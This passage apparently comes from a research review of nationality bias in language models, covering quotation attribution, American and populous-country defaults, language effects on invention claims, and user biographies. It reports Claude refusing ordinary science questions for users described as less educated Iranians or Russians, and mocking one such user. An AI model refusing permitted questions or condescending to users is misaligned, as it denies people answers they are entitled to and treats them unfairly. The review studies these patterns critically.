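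The researchers measured each author's fame as the base-10 logarithm of the number of hits, so 100,000 hits give a score of 5. They then went through the smallest group, Black women, in random order. For each woman, a program looked for a Black man, a White woman and a White man with a similar score and number of quotations. It rejected a set of four if the scores were too far apart, and used no author twice.

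Small errors in matching could add up if the White men were usually a little more famous than the Black women. The program kept a running total of the differences and corrected for it. If the White men chosen so far had a combined score 0.2 higher than the Black women's, and the next Black woman had a score of 5.0, it would look for a White man with a score of 4.8. The researchers ran the whole procedure 100 times in different random orders and kept the best result.

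The final set has 742 authors and 1,991 quotations in each of the four groups. A second set compares Asian, Black, Latino and White authors, with 831 authors and 1,914 quotations in each group. In both sets, average hits differ by less than 1% between the groups. Individual authors are matched less closely. An author typically has about twice or half as many hits as their match in the reference group, but this matters little when comparing group averages.

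GPT-5.1 identified the author of 26.7% of the quotations in the first set. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group, and accuracy was generally lowest for Black women. In the second set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors. Chance can't explain gaps this large. Several quotations may come from the same author, but even if each author were counted once, a 10-point difference would be more than four times its standard error.

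A famous author can have obscure quotations, so for 797 quotations from each group in the first set, Berman and colleagues also searched for the full quotation together with its author's name. The average was slightly higher for Black women than for White men (1.670 against 1.659 on a logarithmic scale).

Differences in profession and period could still matter, because the matching didn't account for them. A line from a Victorian novel may appear in very different kinds of text from a remark by a living athlete. Some Latino and Asian authors also wrote in languages other than English, and different translations of a quotation would make it harder to recognise. This problem would be worse in a comparison of nationalities.

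### Authors whom models leave out

Berman and colleagues also studied what they call suppression, in which a model discusses a quotation without naming its author. They asked models to briefly summarise the context in which each quotation was written, a task where mentioning the author is natural but not required. One version of the prompt contained only the quotation. The other also listed five quotations with their authors, including the one in question.

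The table gives the percentage of replies that named no author in the first version and the percentage that did not name the correct author in the second.

| Model | Prompt | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Quotation only | 47.1 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| | Author supplied | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Quotation only | 54.4 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
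| | Author supplied | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Quotation only | 29.1 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| | Author supplied | 15.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 25.6 |

The gaps in the first version are hard to interpret, because a model can't name an author it doesn't recognise. But some omissions have another cause. GPT-5.1 didn't mention the novelist Alice Walker when asked about the context of a quotation, though it correctly attributed the quotation to her when asked directly. A clearer measure would count only the quotations that a model attributes correctly when asked directly.

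Naming the author in the prompt removes most of this problem, and the large gaps disappear for GPT-5.1 and Claude in this set. They remain for Llama 4 Maverick, which left out or misnamed Black women in 25.6% of replies and White men in 15.1%. GPT-5.1 also had a gap in the second set, where it failed to name 12.1% of Asian authors and 4.2% of White authors. Lack of knowledge can't explain these differences, because the prompt gave the author's name.

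### Do search hits match what a model has read?

A fair match requires authors who appear equally often in the training text, and Google hits only approximate that frequency. Berman and colleagues compared the hit counts with how often each name occurs in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens for training language models. On logarithmic scales, the Pearson correlation between the two counts was 0.85 in the first set and 0.77 in the second. For individual groups it ranged from 0.69 to 0.87.

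These correlations are high, but they don't show that authors from different groups with the same number of Google hits appear equally often in Dolma. If every Asian author appeared half as often as a White author with the same number of hits, the correlation within each group would be just as high as if there were no such difference. It is more important to check whether groups matched on hits also have equal average counts in Dolma.

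Shared names inflate both counts, so they can also make the two measures agree for the wrong reason. Berman and colleagues consider this rare among the authors they study, who are all public figures. Some Arabic or Chinese names can be undercounted because different spellings in the Latin alphabet split one person's mentions.

Dolma is also a substitute for the training text of GPT-5.1 and Claude, which isn't public. A test of nationality could avoid this substitution by using an open model such as OLMo, whose training text researchers can search. They could match Bolivian and Dutch poets by period and number of mentions, counting only mentions that software has linked to the right person, and then ask the same questions about each poet.

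Iferroudjene and colleagues came close to this design. They matched people on Wikidata sitelinks, but they grouped them by language, and people with the same number of sitelinks may differ greatly in how often the training text mentions them. Matching on mentions would be stricter, but it could be hard to find enough Bolivian poets who are mentioned as often as Dutch poets. Adding other professions would help, as long as each Bolivian was still matched with a Dutch person in the same profession.

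## Questions that leave the country open

Suppose someone asks a model for the emergency phone number without saying where they are. The right answer is 911 in Mexico and 112 in Spain, so a model that gives a single number has assumed a country. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, studied such national defaults with LocQA, a test of 44 questions that name no country and cover matters such as the drinking age, the currency and the start of the fiscal year.

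Bilingual annotators translated the 44 questions into 12 languages and recorded the right answer for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language. Spanish has 20 such countries, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. With 49 combinations of language and country, there are 2,156 answers. The annotators avoided words that reveal the country, such as "Knesset" for parliament in Hebrew.

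The 32 models, which ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, received only the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked which of the recorded answers each reply gave. It agreed with the researchers on 92% of 80 sampled judgments.

### Global and regional bias

Global bias measures how often models give the American answer in languages other than English:

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

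P_obs is the share of questions for which the reply includes the US answer. P_exp accounts for answers that happen to coincide. It is the share of the language's countries that have the same answer as the United States, averaged over the questions. A model that picked one of these countries at random for each question and gave its answer would have a global bias of about zero. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate the bias for each of the 11 other languages and average the results.

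Regional bias compares the countries that share a language:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

The researchers calculate P_obs(c) by dividing the number of replies that include country c's answer by the total of these counts for all countries. For P_exp(c), they give country c one point on each question for every country that shares its answer, including c itself, then divide c's points by the total for all countries. A ratio of P_obs(c) to P_exp(c) above 1 means that models over-represent the country.

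Here is an invented example with a language that people speak in four countries:

| Question | A | B | C | D | United States | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | 911 | 112 | 113 | 911 | 911 |
| Drinking age | 18 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 18 |

Half the countries share the American emergency number and none shares the American drinking age, so P_exp is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. The model gave the US answer to one question out of two, so P_obs is 0.5 and the global bias is 0.25.

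The replies match A twice, B twice, C once and D never, so A's observed share is 2/5 = 0.40. A gets two points for the emergency number and three for the drinking age, out of 16 points for all four countries, so its expected share is 5/16 = 0.3125. A's regional bias is therefore 0.40 / 0.3125 = 1.28. C's is 0.8 and D's is 0.

Neither measure works well when a reply lists several answers. Suppose the model lists every answer valid in the four countries and never mentions the United States. "911, 112 or 113" still contains 911, so the global bias is still 0.25. Random single answers would average out to zero because some would miss 911, but a full list always includes it. The regional measure gives A 0.8 and D 2.0 only because D's answers are unusual, even though the list matches all four countries equally often.

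### How much of the score is an American default

On average, 50% of replies contained the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a global bias of 0.24. Bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. A low score can just mean that a model gave few definite answers. In 18% of replies, the judge found neither a valid local answer nor the US one, and individual models ranged from 5% to 51%. These include replies that ask the user which country they mean. The ranking of models stayed similar when the researchers left these replies out (Spearman correlation 0.81).

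Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers into three types. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one (intrusion). In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one (erasure). For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed answered September 17, 1787. In another 8.7%, the answer was correct for the United States and for some of the language's countries but not others (selection). An example is giving 911 as the emergency number when asked in Spanish.

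Intrusion and erasure add up to 24%, which is the whole excess over the expected share. The other American answers, including those in the selection group, make up about 26% of replies, as random choice among the local countries would produce. Selection is therefore weak evidence of a preference for the United States, although a small preference could go undetected because some replies give no definite answer.

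Nearly three-quarters of the excess comes from replies that also gave a correct local answer, and some of these replies were sensible. One question in Korean was "What is my international phone code?" The model replied that it depended on the user's location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. The researchers counted this as intrusion because it included the American code. Their judge looked only for answers from the United States and from countries where people speak the question's language, so it didn't count the Japanese code. The results therefore don't show that models add American answers more often than answers from other foreign countries. Erasure is much better evidence of an American default, but it is much rarer.

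Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, avoided the problem with lists by recording the one country each reply was mainly about and counting comparisons of several countries separately. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, 60 short topics such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and in Chinese. One annotator read all 2,520 replies, and a second agreed with the first on 83% of a sample of 150. The table shows percentages of replies from all seven models combined. Replies not included in the table were about other countries.

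| Instruction | Language | United States | China | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24 | 4 | 46 | 25 |
| None | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 12 | 35 |
| Give only one answer | English | 75 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Give only one answer | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 0 | 43 |

Hardly any replies in Chinese were mainly about the United States, even when the model had to give a single answer. The default country followed the language of the prompt, in models from both countries. In English, most replies didn't focus on one country unless the instructions forced a choice, in which case three-quarters focused on the United States. A prompt that names a topic without asking a question invites a general overview, so the forced version is probably closer to how models respond when someone asks for a single fact. Because the study covered only two languages, it can't show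 whether an American default is stronger in a language such as Indonesian.

### A pull towards populous countries

LocQA also compares countries that share a language. In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Even in English, Australia and New Zealand fell below their expected share.

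Regional bias rose by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in the number of people in a country who speak the language. If a country with 3 million speakers scored 0.90, one with 30 million would score about 1.09. Mor-Lan and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the models as "demographic probability engines". The logarithm of population explains only 41% of the variation between countries, and they didn't adjust for wealth or the amount of text about each country.

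Favouring populous countries isn't clearly a fault either. A Spanish speaker is more likely to live in Mexico than in Honduras, so a model that has to guess should guess Mexico more often. But a model will also omit the Honduran rule if it never learned it. To tell whether a model is defaulting to larger countries or lacks knowledge of smaller ones, the researchers would need to compare each country's score with the model's accuracy when the question names that country.

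### Instruction tuning

A base model continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and good replies. To see whether this step affects national defaults, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so every prompt began with three answered example questions, such as 2 + 2, whose answers are the same in every country.

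Global bias rose after tuning in every model family, while regional bias generally fell. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the rise in global bias a "cultural alignment tax". They found that tuned models also gave more answers per question, which likely explains the rise, since the two increases had a correlation of 0.95.

That correlation also makes the result harder to interpret. If tuning mainly teaches models to list more answers, global bias will rise even if the models are no more inclined to assume that the user is American. A model that used to give only the Italian rule and now gives both the Italian and American rules has a higher global bias score, but an Italian reader still gets the right answer. Comparing only replies that contain a single answer would show whether the default had changed. There is less support for the proposal that regional bias fell because longer lists spread the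 answers over more countries (correlation 0.47, p = 0.15).

### Naming the country

The simplest remedy is for users to name the country they mean. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their test with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" In more accurate models, the American answer made up a larger share of the remaining errors (correlation 0.49 across all models, and 0.64 among those with over 70% accuracy). They conclude that the American default persists as models improve.

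But the share of errors that are American answers can rise while the number of American answers falls. A weak model that makes 40 errors, 8 of them American answers, has a share of 20%. A strong model that makes 10 errors, 4 of them American answers, has a share of 40% with half as many American answers. The judge also flagged any mention of the US answer, even in a comparison such as "unlike in the US". The result is therefore weak evidence that models still default to American answers when the prompt names another country.

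Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models answer much more accurately when the question names the country. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The researchers tested seven models on questions with two options, such as which of two names is more common "here". Accuracy was usually more than 10 points higher when the question was in English and began "I live in [country]" than when it was in the local language and named no country.

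The models evidently had local knowledge that they didn't use. However, the comparison changes both the language and the information about the country, so part of the gap may come from weaker skills in languages such as Bengali. When questions about cities didn't name a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of them, which is arguably the right response. Naming the country also made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotyped.

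Other researchers have kept the language the same and changed only the country. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, wrote 1,700 English questions, such as which agency publishes the census, and presented each one with two different country labels. A model passed a pair only if its preference moved towards the right answer for both countries. A model with 3 billion parameters passed 21.4% of the pairs, and one with 1 billion passed 6.0%. When the researchers trained the same kinds of model on news articles labelled with their country of origin, the figures rose to 24.1% and 7.8%. These models are very small by current standards, so their low scores are weak evidence about leading models, but they show that a country label helps little when a model knows few local facts or hasn't learned what the label means.

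### Who invented the radio?

A user's name or self-description can suggest a country, and so can the language of the question, which is always present. *Same question, different history* measured how the language affects whom a model mentions when several countries claim the same invention. In June 2026, the researchers asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Each dispute had one open question ("Who invented the radio?") and at least two that offered a pair of names in alternating order. The researchers translated these 115 questions into 12 languages and asked each model every version five times, which produced 75,896 usable answers.

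The table shows how often the answers named some of the claimants, in percent.

| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Associated language | In that language | In the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65 | 51 |
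| Carl Scheele | Oxygen | Swedish | 86 | 87 |
| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68 | 69 |
| Alexander Graham Bell | Telephone | English | 100 | 100 |
| Isaac Newton | Calculus | English | 100 | 100 |

Answers that named Popov did not necessarily credit him with the invention. Only 4.6% of answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor, so the language of the question mostly affected which rivals they mentioned. It also didn't increase mentions for everyone, as the figures for Scheele and Paulescu show.

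To estimate the overall effect, the researchers used a logistic regression that adjusted for the length of the answer, the form of the question, the claimant's prominence and how much the claimant's country commemorates them. Asking in a claimant's associated language multiplied the odds of naming that person by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43), which would raise a 50% chance to 64%. The average increase was only 6.3 percentage points because models already named many of the claimants nearly every time. (The lower odds ratio of 1.59 in the previous section comes from a separate analysis of Wikipedia articles.)

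The odds ratio of 1.80 probably understates the effect when someone simply asks who invented something. In each language, 94 of the 115 questions contained two names, and a model tends to repeat names that appear in the question. For open questions alone, the odds ratio was 3.01.

The same design makes the results for the most famous people harder to interpret. Two of the three calculus questions in each language named Newton, and a figure already near 100% can hardly rise, so the study can't show whether asking in English would otherwise help Newton or Bell. It does show an inequality that matters to users. People who ask about the telephone hear of Bell in any language, but people who ask about the radio are much more likely to hear of Popov if they ask in Russian.

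National commemoration seems to explain part of the effect of language. The researchers counted up to eight kinds of honour for each claimant, such as a stamp, a statue or a national holiday, and the effect was larger for claimants with more honours. But the Korean printer Choe Yun-ui and the Swiss mathematician Jost Bürgi had none and still gained 11 and 9 points in their associated languages.

As a control, the researchers included magnetic resonance imaging, whose three main claimants are all associated with English. They expected language to have no effect, because no claimant had a different national language in which models might name them more often. But models named these three people 2 to 4 points more often in English. Gains of that size elsewhere in the study may have nothing to do with nationality, though Popov's 37 points are too many to explain this way. The control also tests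 only English, so it doesn't show whether answers in Russian, for example, name more people in general.

Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, coded which claimants each answer named, and neither coded its own answers. They agreed on 98.4% of 190,607 decisions. They might have missed names in unfamiliar scripts, but the effect remained when the analysis included only claimants whose associated languages use the Latin alphabet (odds ratio 1.49). No person checked the coding. The paper is inconsistent about whether the coding models were given the questions. If they were, they could have mistaken a name in the question for one in the answer.

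The main limitation is that models replied in the user's language 99.2% of the time, so the question and answer languages changed together. A model might name Popov because the question is in Russian or because it is writing for a Russian reader. Asking in Russian for an answer in English would help separate these explanations.

### Local knowledge in the local language

Asking a question in Russian may also make it easier for a model to recall facts it learned mostly from Russian text. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 80 models, using multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and English. The questions about local culture named the country in both the English and local-language versions, so the models didn't have to infer it.

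Models are usually better at English, which can hide any benefit of the local language. The researchers therefore compared two gaps, each equal to a model's estimated ability in the local language minus its ability in English. One gap came from questions about local culture and the other from questions that need no local knowledge:

local-knowledge advantage = gap on local questions − gap on general questions

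In Telugu and Nepali, the models did worse than in English on both kinds of question, but the average gap was much smaller on local questions (−0.27 on the statistical model's scale) than on the others (−1.22), an advantage of 0.95. This advantage was positive for 98% of the combinations of model and language. Weaker language skills could cancel out easier recall, which may help explain why Iferroudjene and colleagues found that asking about people in their own language didn't reliably improve accuracy.

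Translation could account for some of the advantage. The local questions were originally in the local language, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. The general questions come from an English set that translators had already put into the local language. If translated questions are slightly harder, models will do worse in English on the local questions and worse in the local language on the general ones. Both effects increase the calculated advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations of the local questions, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

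### Default units

Units of measurement add little to the evidence of an American default. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for economic output per person, food prices and distances between cities without specifying a unit. The models gave economic output in US dollars 80% of the time, but dollars are the usual unit for international comparisons. They gave food prices per pound for the United States and per kilogram for countries that use kilograms. They gave distances in kilometres every time for Germany, Russia, China and Japan, and in miles 73% of the time for the United States.

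All these questions named the place, so they don't test which country a model assumes when nobody names one. If anything, they show models adapting to the country in the question. The study also shows that an unfamiliar unit can make an answer less accurate. When the largest models had to give economic output in other currencies, their score was 72% lower than in dollars. Asking them to explain their reasoning first removed the loss but roughly quadrupled the cost of an answer.

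### Assuming, stating or asking

Assuming a default country is reasonable when most people who ask a question in a given language need the same answer. Someone who asks in Japanese for the emergency number probably wants the one for Japan. Choosing a default is harder in English. If 45% of the people asking a tax question in English live in the United States, American rules may be the best single guess but are still wrong for the other 55%. The harm from a wrong answer also matters, and it is greater for an emergency number than for the date of a public holiday.

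Defaults based on language are most misleading for people who live abroad. A Chinese student in Germany who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance may get a clear and accurate account of the Chinese system. If the answer names China, the student may notice the mistake, but an answer that only describes "the employment office" and its deadlines could easily mislead them.

A model can reduce this risk by stating which country it assumes. A reader in Spain who sees "In the United States, the number is 911" knows to look further. A short list of answers labeled by country can also work, although a list covering all 20 Spanish-speaking countries would be long. Wang and Suresh recommend that models either ask for the location or state which country the answer covers, but they didn't test whether users then notice more mistakes.

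Models may recognise that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Some left out the country, such as a question about when a television series starts that could refer to Britain or America. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but this overstates their skill because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, no model requested clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

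A system that remembers earlier conversations could sometimes work out the user's country without asking, but current systems do this poorly when the clue comes from a conversation about something else. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) gave models requests, such as for a reliable mobile carrier, along with a long history in which an unrelated conversation revealed where the user lived. On the hardest requests, some of which depended on age or religion instead of location, a standard search for the five most relevant conversations found a useful one less than 1% of the time. The researchers chose clues that had little in common with the request, so ordinary histories should be easier.

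Besides adding a message to the conversation, asking a question can make people check the reply less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, and put deliberate mistakes in some of the replies. When the assistant first asked about their preferences, people were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of the wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. None of the questions concerned the user's country, but someone who has just told a model that they live in Canada could likewise accept a reply that gives American tax rules. The reply should therefore name the country whose rules it gives, even after the user has answered.

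## Nationality cues in names and user descriptions

A nationality cue, such as a name or a description of the user, can lower a model's accuracy, make it more likely to refuse, or change its tone, even when the question has the same answer in every country. A single score often combines these effects.

### Biographies of the user

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which all date from 2023 or 2024.

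Two of the experiments varied the user's country. For the first, the researchers based the educated users' biographies on the web pages of real PhD students, changing the names, countries and universities, and wrote the less educated versions with help from a language model. For the second, they wrote a pair of biographies for the United States and a pair for Iran. The two biographies in each pair differed almost only in education. The table shows Claude's accuracy in percent, averaged over a male and a female version in the first experiment.

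| User | TruthfulQA, first experiment | SciQ, first experiment | TruthfulQA, second experiment | SciQ, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 78.2 | 95.6 | 78.2 | 95.6 |
| Educated American | 79.7 | 95.1 | 76.5 | 94.1 |
| Educated Iranian | 74.1 | 92.1 | 77.4 | 94.8 |
| Educated Chinese | 81.6 | 95.5 | – | – |
| Less educated American | 74.6 | 92.0 | 74.1 | 91.7 |
| Less educated Iranian | 73.6 | 80.0 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
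| Less educated Chinese | 73.2 | 83.8 | – | – |

In the first experiment, Claude did worse for educated Iranians than for educated Americans, by nearly 6 points on TruthfulQA and 3 on SciQ. In the second, it did slightly better for the educated Iranian. The gap seems to depend on the particular biography. The biographies in the first experiment kept the grammar of the original web pages, and one describes its Iranian author as "an PhD student", so Claude may have reacted to the English as well as the country. Claude also did best for the educated Chinese users, which doesn't fit a general bias against foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed almost no difference by country among educated users.

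Claude's accuracy differed much more by nationality when users were described as less educated. On SciQ, it was 12 points less accurate for less educated Iranians than for less educated Americans in the first experiment and 22 points less accurate in the second. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were also less accurate on SciQ for less educated users in the first experiment, with GPT-4 falling from 96% to 93–94% and Llama 3 from 89% to 74–77%. Their accuracy fell about as much for Americans as for users from other countries, so the drops come from the description of the user's education and way of life rather than from nationality.

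Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that models do worse for users from outside the United States, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) repeats this as a finding about all three models. The original results for country alone support this conclusion only for Claude with users from Iran, and not consistently.

Some of the drop may also come from adding any personal details, because the baseline had no biography rather than a neutral one. In the second experiment, Llama 3's accuracy on SciQ was lower for the educated American (67%) than for the less educated one (74%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model simply gave worse answers to less educated people.

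The study uses many questions but very few biographies, so its significance tests can show that Claude reacted to these few texts, but not how it would treat Iranians in general. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the biographies are caricatures. Their less educated Russian, Alexei, writes in broken English about fishing, folk music and his village, so his biography combines nationality with fluency, education and rural life.

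Later experiments extend this work without settling whether newer models still have the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* compares stated user profiles with dialect and adds open-ended answers. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test prompts in the styles of different personas. On two reading tests, accuracy was strongly related to the persona's native language and education. Fourteen of the personas were among the worst for at least six of the models. The rewriting instructions asked for correct American English, so grammar mistakes are an unlikely cause, but some rewritten passages may have been harder to understand. The style only implied the user's nationality, so this is not a repeat of the biography test.

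### Refusals that count as errors

Claude refused to choose an answer for less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time. It refused 3.6% of the time when given no user biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners. The large increase therefore appeared only for users described as both foreign and less educated. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of the time for every group.

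Refusals lower the accuracy figures because the researchers divided correct answers by all questions, including those the model refused. Averaged over both question sets, Claude was about 11 percentage points less accurate for the less educated Iranian and Chinese users than without a biography. It refused about 7 points more often for less educated foreigners, so refusals could account for up to roughly two-thirds of the drop. This is only an estimate, because the refusal rate also includes Alexei, while the accuracy figure does not.

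Many of these refusals can't be due to missing knowledge. For example, Claude declined to tell less educated Iranians about the radioactive process used in nuclear power plants, but answered the same question correctly for everyone else. It also avoided topics such as anatomy, women's health, drugs and Judaism with less educated users from Iran or Russia. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have taught the model to avoid answering people it might misinform, but they didn't test this.

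Refusals also caused the largest gap in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the July 2026 test that puts names from seven nationality groups into logic puzzles. For 23 of its 29 models, accuracy with each group of names was within 4.7 points of accuracy with the letters X and Y. The other six models didn't share a pattern:

| Model | Largest difference from X and Y (points) | Names |
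|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −34.1 | Japanese |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −9.5 | French |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −9.1 | Japanese |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.5 | African |
| Gemma 3 12B | −4.8 | French |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +4.8 | Russian |

Taking the largest of seven differences for each model also makes gaps of a few points likely even if names have no effect.

DeepSeek-R1 7B is the clear exception. It failed to answer 46% of the puzzles with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. When it answered, it was right 51% to 57% of the time for every nationality, barely better than guessing between yes and no. If its accuracy on answered puzzles were 54% for both groups, it would score 29% on Indian names (0.54 × 54%) and 7% on Japanese names (0.13 × 54%). The difference in unanswered puzzles alone would therefore create a gap of 22 points, and the actual gap was about 21.

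"Refusal" may be too strong a word here, because the researchers counted any reply that didn't start with yes or no. They had also switched off the reasoning step that this model normally uses. The refusal rate varied from 46% to 72% depending on the activity in the puzzle, such as a party or a meeting. The model seems unstable in general, and its results are weak evidence of how it treats Japanese people.

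### Stereotyped guesses from names

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether models rely on stereotypes when they lack information. It doesn't require them to recall any facts. In one example, an Indian family and an Iraqi family are each selling a home, and the model must choose which home is hard to sell because it smells. The correct choice is "Unknown", as it often is in BBQ, because the text doesn't include that information. Other versions add a sentence that reveals the answer.

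Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, replaced the nationalities with typical first names, such as Santhosh and Hussein. They collected ten names for each of 68 nationalities and made three versions of every question with different names, 9,240 in total. They then compared results for the original and renamed questions using BBQ's bias score. For questions whose answer is "Unknown", the score is

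bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × s/n − 1)

where n is the number of answers that pick one of the two people or groups, and s is the number of those that match the stereotype. If wrong answers match the stereotype half the time, the second part is 0. If they always match it, the second part is 1. Multiplying by the error rate keeps the score low for a model that rarely guesses.

| Model | Accuracy, nationality | Accuracy, name | Bias, nationality | Bias, name | Errors remaining |
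|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.006 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.2% | 85.7% | 0.102 | 0.014 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet | 82.2% | 88.4% | 0.107 | 0.035 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku | 38.1% | 40.6% | 0.290 | 0.091 | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.5% | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.012 | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.9% | 85.2% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 92% |

The last column is the error rate with names divided by the error rate with nationalities. For GPT-4o it is 3.4 / 5.0 = 68%. Pelosio and colleagues emphasise how many errors remain, but a smaller share of those errors match the stereotype. By the formula, about 84% of GPT-4o's wrong answers matched it when the question stated nationalities, and about 58% did when it used names, where an even split would be 50%. Claude Haiku mostly went on guessing and made nearly as many errors with names, but the share that matched the stereotype fell from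 73% to 58%.

Names may produce lower scores only because they are weaker cues. A model that doesn't connect the name Hussein with Iraq can't apply a stereotype about Iraqis, however strong that stereotype is. Pelosio and colleagues point out that many names are used in several countries, and that Mohammed is now one of the most common names for newborns in Britain. Asking each model to guess the nationality each name suggests would show whether it recognised the cue.

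Stereotypes had little effect when the text gave the answer. In those cases, GPT-4o answered 96.4% of questions correctly when the text used nationalities and 99.4% when it used names, and its bias scores were close to zero. This is reassuring for ordinary questions with a definite answer, though the models date from around 2024 and may have seen the BBQ benchmark in training.

### Names in factual questions

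The closest test of factual recall found that nationality cues in names had almost no effect. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) put a named person into questions about 1,742 facts. In one template, the person travels to a country on business and has to fill in government forms. The model must say which official language to use, and the correct answer does not depend on the person's name.

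The researchers used 50 common names from each of five languages, written in the Latin alphabet for the English questions. They tested nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Three of them are shown here, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | English names | Arabic names | Japanese names | Korean names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
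| Qwen 4B | 80.1 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.7 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 77.8 |

Arabic names gave lower accuracy than English ones in seven of the nine models, but the average difference across all nine was 0.4 points. The largest drop from English names in any model was 1.1 points, for Qwen 4B with Arabic names. There may be a small effect, but it would hardly matter to a user. Replacing invented names with real ones in each of the five languages also had no consistent effect. Liu and colleagues didn't test commercial models, and the name belonged to a character in the question instead of the user, so the result doesn't contradict the findings about Claude.

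Names mattered more in older systems. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tested models that find an answer in a supplied passage. When the answer was a person, the researchers changed the name everywhere it appeared and nothing else in the passage. On two question sets, BERT's accuracy was 8.4 and 9.8 points lower with Chinese names than with American ones. The differences were about 4 points for SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to predict whole phrases. Accuracy with French names was about the same as with American ones.

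Much of the drop in accuracy came from replacing the original names, whatever the nationality of the new ones. On one of these sets, TriviaQA, BERT's accuracy fell by 19 points when American names replaced the originals. Using Chinese names instead lowered it further, by about half that amount. The original names had let the model use what it already associated with a person, such as being an author, instead of relying on the passage. On three other sets, where human annotators had checked the passages for the answer, American replacements lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. The nationality comparison covers only the two sets with less reliable passages, so it probably shows the effect at its largest.

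### Tone and content

Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the replies in which a model hadn't chosen an option. They found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those Claude gave to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for educated users. In one reply, Claude correctly told Alexei that the diagram in the question was a bar graph, but imitated his broken English. It refused to answer another question because "it seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". These percentages group users by education, so they don't show how much nationality contributed.

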